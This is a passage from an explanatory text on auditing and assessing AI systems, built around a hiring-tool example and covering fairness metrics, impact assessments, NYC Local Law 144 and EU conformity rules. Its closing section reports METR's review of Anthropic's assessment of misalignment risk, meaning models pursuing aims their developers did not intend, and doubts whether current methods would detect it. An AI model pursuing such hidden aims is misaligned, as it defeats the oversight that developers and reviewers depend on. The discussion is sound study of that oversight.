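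In the hiring case, the employer's directors should make the choice, within the limits of discrimination law, because they are deciding whom to employ and can be asked for their reasons. The vendor should report both results, because reporting only that the tool passes the equal opportunity test would in effect make the choice for its customers.

### Who counts as qualified

Unlike the four-fifths rule, equal opportunity depends on a record of who is qualified, and that record can be biased. In the hiring case, it may come from the recruiters whose decisions trained the tool. Suppose they wrongly marked 50 women as unqualified because of career gaps. The true number of qualified women is then 160, or 40% of the women, the same share as among the men. If the tool shortlisted only four of those 50, it shortlisted 48 of the 160 qualified women, or 30%, against 40% of qualified men. The tool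 still passes when checked against the recruiters' record, because the same prejudice shaped both the ranking and the record.

Better records are hard to get because an employer can see how well its hires do their jobs, but never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. It could have a second group of assessors judge a sample of applications without seeing the dates, or interview some applicants whom the tool ranked low. Both cost money, and the assessors may have prejudices of their own. An employer that relies on equal opportunity should at least be able to say who decided that an applicant was qualified, and how.

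### Datasheets and model cards

That information should be in a datasheet, which describes a dataset, mainly for auditors and for engineers who might train a model on it. To earn the best grades in Hauschke and Hildebrandt's specification, a developer must document who collected the data, how, and what they did with it afterwards. The developer must also check whether the data suit the intended setting and whether they contain potential bias or proxies, which are details, such as employment dates, that stand in for something sensitive. A good datasheet for the hiring tool would state that "qualified" means "a recruiter invited this person to an interview".

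A model card describes the trained model and ideally reports its performance for separate groups of people. The employer could then learn from the vendor's card that the tool has equal true-positive rates but a selection ratio of 0.70, and ask about this before buying.

Developers tend to leave out the parts that would help most with such questions. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on the same site in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section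 on what to consider before using the data had the least content.

Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, including students and hobbyists, so a company selling hiring software might write more complete cards. A complete card can also be wrong, and neither count measures accuracy.

### When the output is text

So far the tool has produced rankings, which are easy to count. If the vendor rebuilds it on a large language model that writes recruiters a paragraph about each applicant, testers will have no correct paragraph to compare each one with. Spiekermann and Winkler give an example from 2017. When a user told Amazon's Alexa "I am so sad", it said it wished it had arms to cuddle them. The Russian company Yandex's assistant replied, "No one said life is a fun event". A tester can mark one of these answers wrong only after someone has decided whether the assistant should offer comfort or encourage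 toughness.

The vendor therefore has to write questions for judging each paragraph, much like VCIO indicators, such as whether it mentions the career gap or speculates about the applicant's commitment. The team can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the gap, and generate several paragraphs for each, since the same input can produce different text. People or another model then grade the results. If a model does the grading, people need to check a sample of its grades.

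Rare faults are easy to miss. If a team reads 300 randomly chosen paragraphs and finds no offensive remark, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or 20 people among 2,000 applicants. The results also apply only to the version tested, because a new instruction to the model or an update from its supplier can change the paragraphs. The vendor has to repeat the tests after such a change and can't rely on the supplier's model card, which describes the model and not the hiring tool.

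The employer can still use selection rates if it measures them later in the process, by counting how many men and women recruiters invite to interview after reading the paragraphs. The count won't show which sentence put a recruiter off, but it will show the effect on applicants, which a review of the text alone would miss.

### Does measuring a value replace it?

A common objection to measuring values is that people end up pursuing whatever is easy to measure. The VDE specification, which includes environmental questions under fairness, gives this objection some support. Its question about renewable electricity in data centres has a separate answer for each of the seven grades, from less than 20% to at least 99%, while its question about risks to marginalised groups has only three answers above "no". This is surely because the share of renewable electricity can be expressed as a percentage,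 not because it matters more to fairness. The 2020 report acknowledges that the choice of indicators depends partly on the available data.

People may also meet a target without serving its purpose. The hiring tool shortlists 56 women and would need to shortlist 64 to reach a ratio of 0.80. If the vendor adds eight *unqualified* women, the true-positive rates remain equal and the tool passes both tests. But no qualified woman benefits, and recruiters have eight more applications to reject. This is a practical risk, since practitioners do misuse fairness toolkits.

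But even if nobody measured fairness, the vendor would still be optimising a number, because its engineers train the tool to match past recruiters' decisions. Nobody would know that women reach the shortlist less often, and the carer in 900th place would have only her own case to point to. Counting gives her, the employer and a court the same figures to argue from, even if they disagree about what the figures mean.

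Using several measures also makes cheating harder. After the vendor adds its eight women, 31% of the women on the shortlist are unqualified, up from 21%, while the figure for men is still 20%. Anyone who checked this third measure would notice the increase. The VCIO report similarly treats each indicator as a necessary condition, so a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another.

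This reply is convincing for selection rates but less so for values such as dignity. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write verifiable requirements for some intangible concerns. An applicant may feel humiliated that no human read her application, even if every ratio is perfect. The vendor could survey applicants and calculate a dignity score, but a high average would not resolve her complaint. For such values, it would be more honest to record that no good measure exists and have the people responsible for the tool explain their decision to those it affects.

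## How does an impact assessment work?

An impact assessment forecasts a system's likely harms and benefits. It is meant to come earlier than a fairness test, which usually happens after the tool is built because it needs results to analyze.

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the effects of a major project, such as a dam, and to compare it with alternatives, including not building it. An agency that has done the study properly may still go ahead with the project.

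Data protection law later adopted and strengthened the method. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. If the risk stays high despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the use. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised that solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects always require such an assessment. In the hiring case, no recruiter reads the 1,800 applications below the cut-off, so those decisions are hard to describe as anything but automated, although the employer might reply that its recruiters make them.

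### The usual steps

AI impact assessments mostly follow the same order. The employer would describe the tool and its purpose, which is to spare recruiters from reading 2,000 applications. It would then list the people affected: the applicants and also the recruiters, whose work changes.

Next it would rate each possible harm by likelihood and severity. Suppose 240 of the 2,000 applicants have a career gap. If gaps made no difference and these applicants were otherwise like the rest, about 24 of them would reach the top 200. In a trial run, six do, so 18 people lose their place. The employer hires one in five of the applicants its recruiters read about, so those 18 people lose between three and four jobs in total. This harm is almost certain, but it may look moderate at a single employer. If 300 employers use the same tool, the same people may be turned away by all of them, and only the vendor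 can notice.

Some organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them, which can mislead because a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). Human rights assessments tend to give severity more weight and break it down into how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

The employer would then choose its measures, such as having recruiters read a random sample of applications from below the cut-off. Somebody with authority decides whether to go ahead. Ideally the employer publishes the result and repeats the assessment when something changes, for instance when it starts using the tool to recruit managers.

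### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government turns these steps into a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments must complete it when they automate all or part of an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 institutions are covered, and the systems in scope include AI tools for screening résumés. Private employers are not covered, so suppose the employer in the hiring case is a federal department.

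The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The sample questions below paraphrase the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Part | Questions | Maximum points | A question the department would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Have you considered processes without automation? |
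| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Could any variable be a proxy for a protected characteristic? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern employment, benefits, licences or another listed area? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How serious is it if the system wrongly overlooks someone? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination? |
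| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Did you consult the people most affected? |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Can people challenge the decision? |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

Impact and data together make up 107 of the 169 risk points. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns little or nothing, but lenient for risk questions, because a department that has never looked into a danger gets the fewest points for it.

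If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, it deducts nothing.

Say the hiring tool gets 93 risk points. That is 55% of 169, which puts it at level III of four. The threshold for the deduction is 80% of 77, or 61.6 points. If the department has 62 mitigation points, its score becomes

93 × 0.85 = 79.05, and 79.05 / 169 = 46.8%,

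which is level II. With 61 mitigation points, the tool would have stayed at level III.

The level determines what the department has to do. The duties in the table appear in both the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the draft amendments in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so departments should take the exact wording from the version in force.

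| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical effects | Brief, reversible | Short-term, probably reversible | Lasting, hard to reverse | Permanent |
| Expert review, with at least a summary published | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
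| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A human | A human |
| Approval from above the programme | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, testing for bias, monitoring, and telling people how to challenge a decision. Under the 2024 draft, anyone refused a benefit or service at level II or above would also have received a plain explanation of the main factors behind the refusal.

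The extra mitigation point makes a big difference to the hiring tool's requirements. At level III, a person has to make the final decision, which is hard to reconcile with leaving 1,800 applications unread. At level II, the tool could reject applicants by itself, and the department's most senior official would no longer have to approve it.

The deduction gives departments a reason to build safeguards early, and it never lowers a system by more than one level. A system with a raw score above about 88% stays at level IV whatever its safeguards, but one with a raw score of 76% to 88% can drop to level III. Because the full deduction applies once the mitigation score reaches 80%, a department just short of that can gain the whole deduction by finding one more point, which need not come from the safeguard that matters most for its applicants. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation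 score would remove this jump, but departments could still choose the easiest points.

Departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. In the first round, many of the mitigation questions ask about plans, such as whether there *will* be a way to challenge decisions. In the second round, the department has to say whether those safeguards exist, and it publishes the results of this round. It must review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Extending the hiring tool to a new group of applicants would require an updated assessment, but a security patch would not.

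### Other assessments

International bodies have published several alternatives, all of them voluntary unless a government or customer demands them.

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is the European expert group's 2020 checklist, which turns the group's seven requirements into questions for a team to discuss. ALTAI recommends assessing the effects on fundamental rights before using the list, so it works better for reviewing a system's design than for deciding whether the system should exist.

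HUDERIA comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 for use by public bodies and companies. The method has four parts: an analysis of the context, a process for involving stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan for mitigation and remedies. The first part includes whether AI is a suitable solution to the problem. HUDERIA also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law, which an employer's own assessment would probably leave out.

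UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023, mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems. Officials first describe the project and explain why they prefer AI to other ways of reaching the same goal, and then work through UNESCO's ethical principles. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, focuses mainly on how an organisation runs its assessments, with guidance on when to assess, who should take part, who approves the result and how to record it.

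| Method | Who fills it in | Does it score? | Can it end in "do not build"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | The federal department using the system | Yes, with four levels | Not through the score; at levels III and IV an approver can refuse |
| ALTAI | Developers or deployers | No pass mark | Only if the team decides so |
| HUDERIA | Public bodies or companies | Rates severity and likelihood, without a pass mark | Yes, if AI proves unsuitable or the risks unacceptable |
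| UNESCO's assessment | Mainly public buyers, with help from vendors | No pass mark | Yes, if another approach would do |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | The organisation sets its own scales | Yes, if its own rules restrict the use |

The last column shows what each method allows. None of the five requires an organisation to abandon a system because of a particular answer, but under the GDPR an outside authority can reject a system.

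### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has an assessment of its own, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, three groups of deployers will owe one before they first use such a system:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

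The first two groups do not have to assess systems that run critical infrastructure. The vendor never has to do this assessment, although a deployer may rely on one the vendor has already done.

Hiring is a high-risk use under the Act, but an ordinary private employer is in none of the three groups. It would not have to assess the tool's effects on applicants' rights, although a city council buying the same tool would. This difference is hard to justify from the carer's point of view, since missing out on a job in a shop can harm her as much as missing out on one at the town hall. The GDPR's assessment, which the private employer would very probably have to carry out, gives her some protection, as do the employer's other duties under the Act.

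The council would have to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, and which groups the tool is likely to affect. It would also have to set out the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the tool, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. If a data protection assessment already covers some of this, the council would only need to add the rest.

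The council then notifies the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises AI products, of the results. Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval or set a level of risk at which the council must abandon the system. It does require the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire that deployers will fill in and submit with their notification. Questionnaires make assessments easier to compare, but a council in a hurry may do no more than fill in the form.

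### What published assessments show

Canada is a good place to look for evidence because departments must publish their results. By August 2024 they had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about systems at the immigration department, according to Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. That is few for some 97 institutions, although nobody can tell how many were missing without knowing how many systems needed one. The start was slow. At an early stage only the Treasury Board itself had submitted an assessment, according to a newspaper report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The government has since released a first version of a public register of its AI systems, which should make missing assessments easier to spot.

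Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the process, told Kaye that the quality of the assessments had improved over five years but remained uneven. Early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff could describe the software but might know little about law or human rights. Because Deshaies was judging his own programme, his admission that quality is uneven is more credible than his claim that it has improved.

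William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, gives more independent evidence that it is useful. The published assessments are the main public source of information on the systems that sort his clients' applications. One, for a work permit programme, came with an analysis by gender and age that departments had seldom released before. It helped Tao and other lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the system categorises applicants. This is only one case, but it shows that an assessment can be useful to people outside the department even if it doesn't change what the department does.

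The scores are much harder to use. A Government of Canada *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* document for a system that handles employment insurance recalculations reports 30 points and level I. Another, for a similar system, reports 27 points and level II, so readers who compare systems by points alone can get the order wrong. The scale probably changed. An earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 points instead of 169. On that scale, 27 points would be 21%, which is still level I, so the second assessment must have used an even shorter scale.

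One published assessment covers a pilot similar to the hiring case, in which AI was used to evaluate job candidates. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* gave the pilot 28 points and level I, the lowest. Candidates could ask for a different selection procedure and challenge their results, which may justify the low rating. Still, the EU AI Act treats software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of its questionnaire score. A scoring system can take account of such safeguards, but an optimistic project team can understate risk more easily in a questionnaire than under a fixed list of high-risk uses.

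### Who does the grading

In most of these methods, the organisation that wants the system also assesses it, as in nearly all the tools that Ayling and Chapman collected. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* of an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases is typical. The respondent is a team within the human capital management group that was introducing the assistant. Such a team has an interest in a low score, and it can honestly believe that the impact on people's economic interests is "moderate" where an outsider would call it "high".

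Clearer standards would leave less room for this. A witness who had helped introduce the directive told Canadian MPs that departments had looked for a standard to meet but nobody had developed one, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Defenders of self-assessment can say that insiders know the system best and that the exercise is partly meant to make them think. The vendor and the recruiters would have to teach an outside assessor most of what they already know. Environmental assessment shows that outside involvement is possible, since Canada has a separate agency for it, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada. But that agency aims to finish its assessments within two years, and a department that wants to sort job applications next spring won't wait that long.

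Expert review is a reasonable compromise, and the 2024 draft would have had the experts examine the assessment as well as the system. But the department's own score decides whether a review takes place, so a team that underrates its system enough to reach level I avoids the experts who might have noticed that the score was too low. Spot checks on a random sample of level I assessments would deal with this at modest cost.

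Publishing the results also helps, if someone reads them. Tao had a reason to, because clients' cases depended on the results, but an applicant for one customer-service job is unlikely to study a questionnaire before applying.

### Whether anyone asks the applicants

The Canadian questionnaire covers consultation with the people most affected and with those the system will harm, but a department may answer "no" to both and give its reasons. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consults nobody can still get 67, or 87%, and receive the full deduction. The Government of Canada (2025) only recommends including affected groups in expert reviews "where possible". Article 27 doesn't require consultation either, although the Act's preamble suggests it.

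Employers can fairly object that future applicants are hard to consult, because the people who will apply next year don't yet know that they will. Those who turn up to a meeting may not be typical, and an applicant may hesitate to criticise a company she hopes to work for. But the employer could ask last year's applicants anonymously, or pay a carers' charity and a disability organisation for their time. The people consulted could point out, without understanding the model, that five years of caring looks like idleness on an application form. Engineers might take months to think of that, and asking before the tool is in use costs little.

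An organisation can also collect comments without acting on them. The Canadian form helps prevent this by requiring departments to explain how they documented and addressed the feedback. HUDERIA goes further by making stakeholder engagement part of the method, with its findings meant to inform the rating of harms. A simple change to the Canadian scoring would be to allow the 15% deduction only to departments that have consulted affected people.

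### When it is too late to stop

By the time anyone fills in the questionnaire, a project usually has a budget and a manager who has promised results. Canada partly addresses this by requiring the first assessment at the start of the design phase. The pay assistant's published assessment, for example, dates from that phase. But even then, the department has already chosen automation as its likely solution.

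The questionnaire reflects this in a question about the consequences of not deploying the system. The five ready-made answers are that the department could not deliver the service at all, or not in time, or that the service would cost too much, be of lower quality or miss its performance targets. A department that expects no serious consequence has to choose "other" and write that in.

A buyer should do the assessment before it signs the contract. An employer that discovers the problem with career gaps a month after signing has already paid for the licence and trained its recruiters, and will look for reasons to continue. It can still lower the cut-off or add a random sample, but it is unlikely to stop using the system.

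A useful practice from environmental law is to assess the option of doing nothing as carefully as the project itself. If a recruiter needs three minutes per application, reading all 2,000 takes 100 hours and reading only the tool's top 200 takes ten. The tool saves 90 hours in filling 40 jobs, or two and a quarter hours per job. The employer may decide that this saving justifies the licence fee and the risk to applicants like the carer, or it may decide to have its recruiters read every application.

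## What can an audit establish, and who should carry it out?

Suppose the employer decides the saving is worth it and buys the tool. The employer's impact assessment was a forecast, but after a year there are rankings, shortlists and hires, so someone can audit what the tool did. The audit's criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own principles. Some audits are done before launch and rely on records and tests instead of results from use.

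An auditor can examine an organisation's procedures, a model, or a system in use, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. The vendor may follow its fairness procedure exactly and still sell a model that penalises career gaps. Even if the model treats gaps fairly in the vendor's tests, the employer's cut-off at 200 may exclude most carers. The choice of auditor also matters, because insiders see more than outsiders but have more reason to keep quiet about what they find.

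| | The company's own staff | A contractor the company pays | An outsider with no such tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedures** | Can find out whether engineers really follow the rules, but may hesitate to report a manager | Can compare records with the rules, but often sees only the projects the client selects | Can usually read only what the company publishes |
| **Model** | The vendor's staff can test every version and trace a fault to the training data, but customers have to trust them | Can run whatever tests the contract allows, but may not get the training data | Can submit invented applications and compare the scores, but can rarely find the cause |
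| **System in use** | The employer's staff can follow applicants from ranking to interview, but can't see other employers' results | Can calculate selection rates for one client, but may need its permission to publish them | Can send in matched applications or interview applicants, but sees few of the outcomes |

Outsiders have made some of the best-known discoveries about biased AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites an external audit of facial analysis systems that found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. It also notes that external audits tend to come after a product has already affected people, and that the auditors normally see only the product's outputs.

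### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, therefore designed an audit that a company's own staff can complete before launch. A dedicated team checks the product against the company's declared principles in five stages, producing documents at each one. At the vendor, the audit would go roughly as follows.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the tool is for and which principles apply, and hardly touch the software. The product team supplies its project proposal and a statement of its ethical aims. The auditors write a social impact assessment and an ethical review of the intended use, with help from independent experts and marginalised groups, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions.
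2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who built what and who could act on their findings. They interview engineers about choices that seemed reasonable separately but may combine badly, such as learning from past recruiters and keeping employment dates. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and what would follow.
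3. **Artifact collection.** "Artifacts" are the documents that development should have produced, including datasheets and model cards. The auditors go through a checklist, and if something is missing they can make the team write it or write it themselves.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the tool fail, starting with the most serious risks on their list. They might submit applications that are identical except for five years of caring. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
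5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. They put everything in a "design history file", an idea from medical device regulation, so that others can later reconstruct the main decisions. Managers may launch the tool, delay it or drop it.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The audit reveals that the booth would work badly for some autistic people and for people whose culture has different norms about smiling. More varied training data might be enough to fix this. The other client wants software to screen for child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family, so the company might have to cancel the project.

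Invented clients cannot show whether a real company would cancel anything. The framework also has no pass mark. If the tool shortlists women less often than men, the vendor's engineers will ask how close to equal is close enough. Safety engineers usually have a threshold for tolerable risk, and Raji and colleagues hope AI ethics will develop something similar. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share interests with the company they examine, so an audit can turn into reputation management.

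### The audit at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, brought in outside auditors in the last quarter of 2021. Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe the audit in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. They observed the company for twelve months, sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

The audit assessed AstraZeneca against the ethics principles the company had published a year earlier. A large professional services firm reviewed how AI was governed across the company, then examined selected projects through interviews and documents. It did not test models or inspect code or datasets, which surprised some employees. One said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

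The hardest problems were organisational. People disagreed about what counted as AI, and some managers and statisticians didn't want extra rules for methods they had used for years. The company stopped looking for a definition and instead listed examples, which excluded a routine statistical test but included an automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial. The list was practical, but it did not give the auditors an inventory of the company's systems. They depended on the business to choose projects for close examination, and a department could have left out an embarrassing one.

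Purchased systems were also hard to audit. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied that they had tried to get access to it and failed. The employer in the hiring case would have the same problem unless its contract with the vendor gave auditors a right to see the data.

The audit seems to have done some good before it began, because managers started talking to their teams about the principles and departments set up procedures that they would soon have to show. Even so, people in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the document explaining how to apply the principles. Although the audit was fairly light, it took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year.

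An audit like this can establish whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. As Mökander and Floridi say, it cannot establish what self-learning systems do to people over time. They also did not measure whether any system improved. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which is a reason to give more weight to the unflattering findings than to the favourable ones. The results were meant for the company's own decision-makers, so hiring an external auditor did not by itself inform patients or the public.

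### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City made publication compulsory. Its Local Law 144 dates from 2021 and took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city has three main duties:

- Every year, an independent auditor with no financial stake in the employer must calculate how often the tool selects, or how highly it scores, people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compare each group's rate with the highest.
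- The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.
- The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. Applicants may ask for another procedure, but the employer has to provide one only if some other law requires it, for example because of a disability.

The law sets no minimum result, so an employer could publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit also doesn't cover age, disability or caring responsibilities, so the penalty for career gaps would show up only if it lowered the figures for women or for an ethnic group. Auditors also decide much for themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret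 it.

Even the arithmetic can mislead. A vendor may supply data from many employers, and the city's own worked example appears to merge such data across jobs, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Suppose the tool ranks applicants for two jobs:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 40 of 100 (40%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 0.70 |
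| Technical support | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| **Merged** | **100 of 400 (25%)** | **98 of 400 (24.5%)** | **0.98** |

Women do worse in both jobs, but the merged figures look almost equal because most women applied for the job with more places on the shortlist. An auditor who followed the example could report a ratio of 0.98 in good faith. The paper recommends calculating the ratio for each job.

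### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* reports a study from the autumn of 2023 in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and 14 of those had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about other employers, such as supermarkets.

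The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The employer decides whether any of these conditions applies, so the figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. In the hiring case, the ranking is all that counts for the 1,800 unread applications, so the law should apply. Another employer could buy the same software, say that its recruiters give the ranking and the cover letter equal weight, and not need an audit.

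An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, and the researchers call this "null compliance". The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the report where nobody can find it, or be withholding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York.

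Some evidence suggests that employers hid bad results. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that contained two low ratios, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

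This would be a rational choice, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and the city has to discover the violation before it can impose one. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum in court. The employers with the worst results have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't cover them. The published audits are mostly the ones that employers were willing to show, so they can't establish how biased hiring tools in New York are or whether the law has reduced the bias.

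The city could fix part of this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, and to explain why if it claims the law doesn't apply to it. A missing declaration would then be a clear violation, and a false one could be investigated. A central register of audits, which the law also lacks, would have saved the students a lot of searching.

### How the city enforced the law

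The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had been given no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller suggests one reason for the silence. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that in one case the helpline advised the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken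 the law.

The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence and the data. Neither review could reveal much about companies that had published nothing.

*Null Compliance* says that the law doesn't allow the department to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does and that the department rarely did so. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence when most test complaints were misdirected and employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints.

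This may change. The department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in early 2026, and it now has more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

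### Conformity assessment in the EU

New York regulates the employer, partly because a city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. The EU AI Act places the main check on the vendor. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a vendor will have to complete a *conformity assessment* before selling such a system, to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

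| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification by face, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems in other cases | A notified body |
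| Regulated products, such as lifts, that contain AI as a safety component | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, normally a notified body |

A *notified body* is an independent testing organisation that an EU country has designated for this work. It examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can demand access to the training data. It can also run its own tests and, if all other checks prove insufficient, examine the model itself. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically.

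The vendor in the hiring case may assess itself. It has to check its quality management system and documentation, and confirm that its design process and monitoring plans match the documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on its product. No outsider needs to look at the tool first, although regulators can ask for the documents later. If the vendor substantially modifies the tool, it has to repeat the procedure.

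The Act's preamble defends this choice, at least for the early years, by saying that professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with risks of this kind. Cost also matters. The European Commission estimated that certifying a system under the 2021 draft would cost €16,800–23,000 on average, and Mökander and Floridi report that critics thought this too low. Still, it is odd to require less outside scrutiny for a tool that decides which applications people read than for a lift.

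The EU also lets providers judge whether some of the rules cover them. A provider may conclude that a system is not high-risk, even though its use is listed as such, because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the provider must document its reasons and show them to regulators on request, and it cannot use this exception for a system that profiles people. A tool that ranks applicants on their personal histories profiles them, so its vendor could not avoid the rules as easily as an employer in New York can.

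### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside review is harder when there is no agreed test. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, faced this problem when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026.

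In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's risk assessment was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement therefore offers little reassurance about the next, more capable model.

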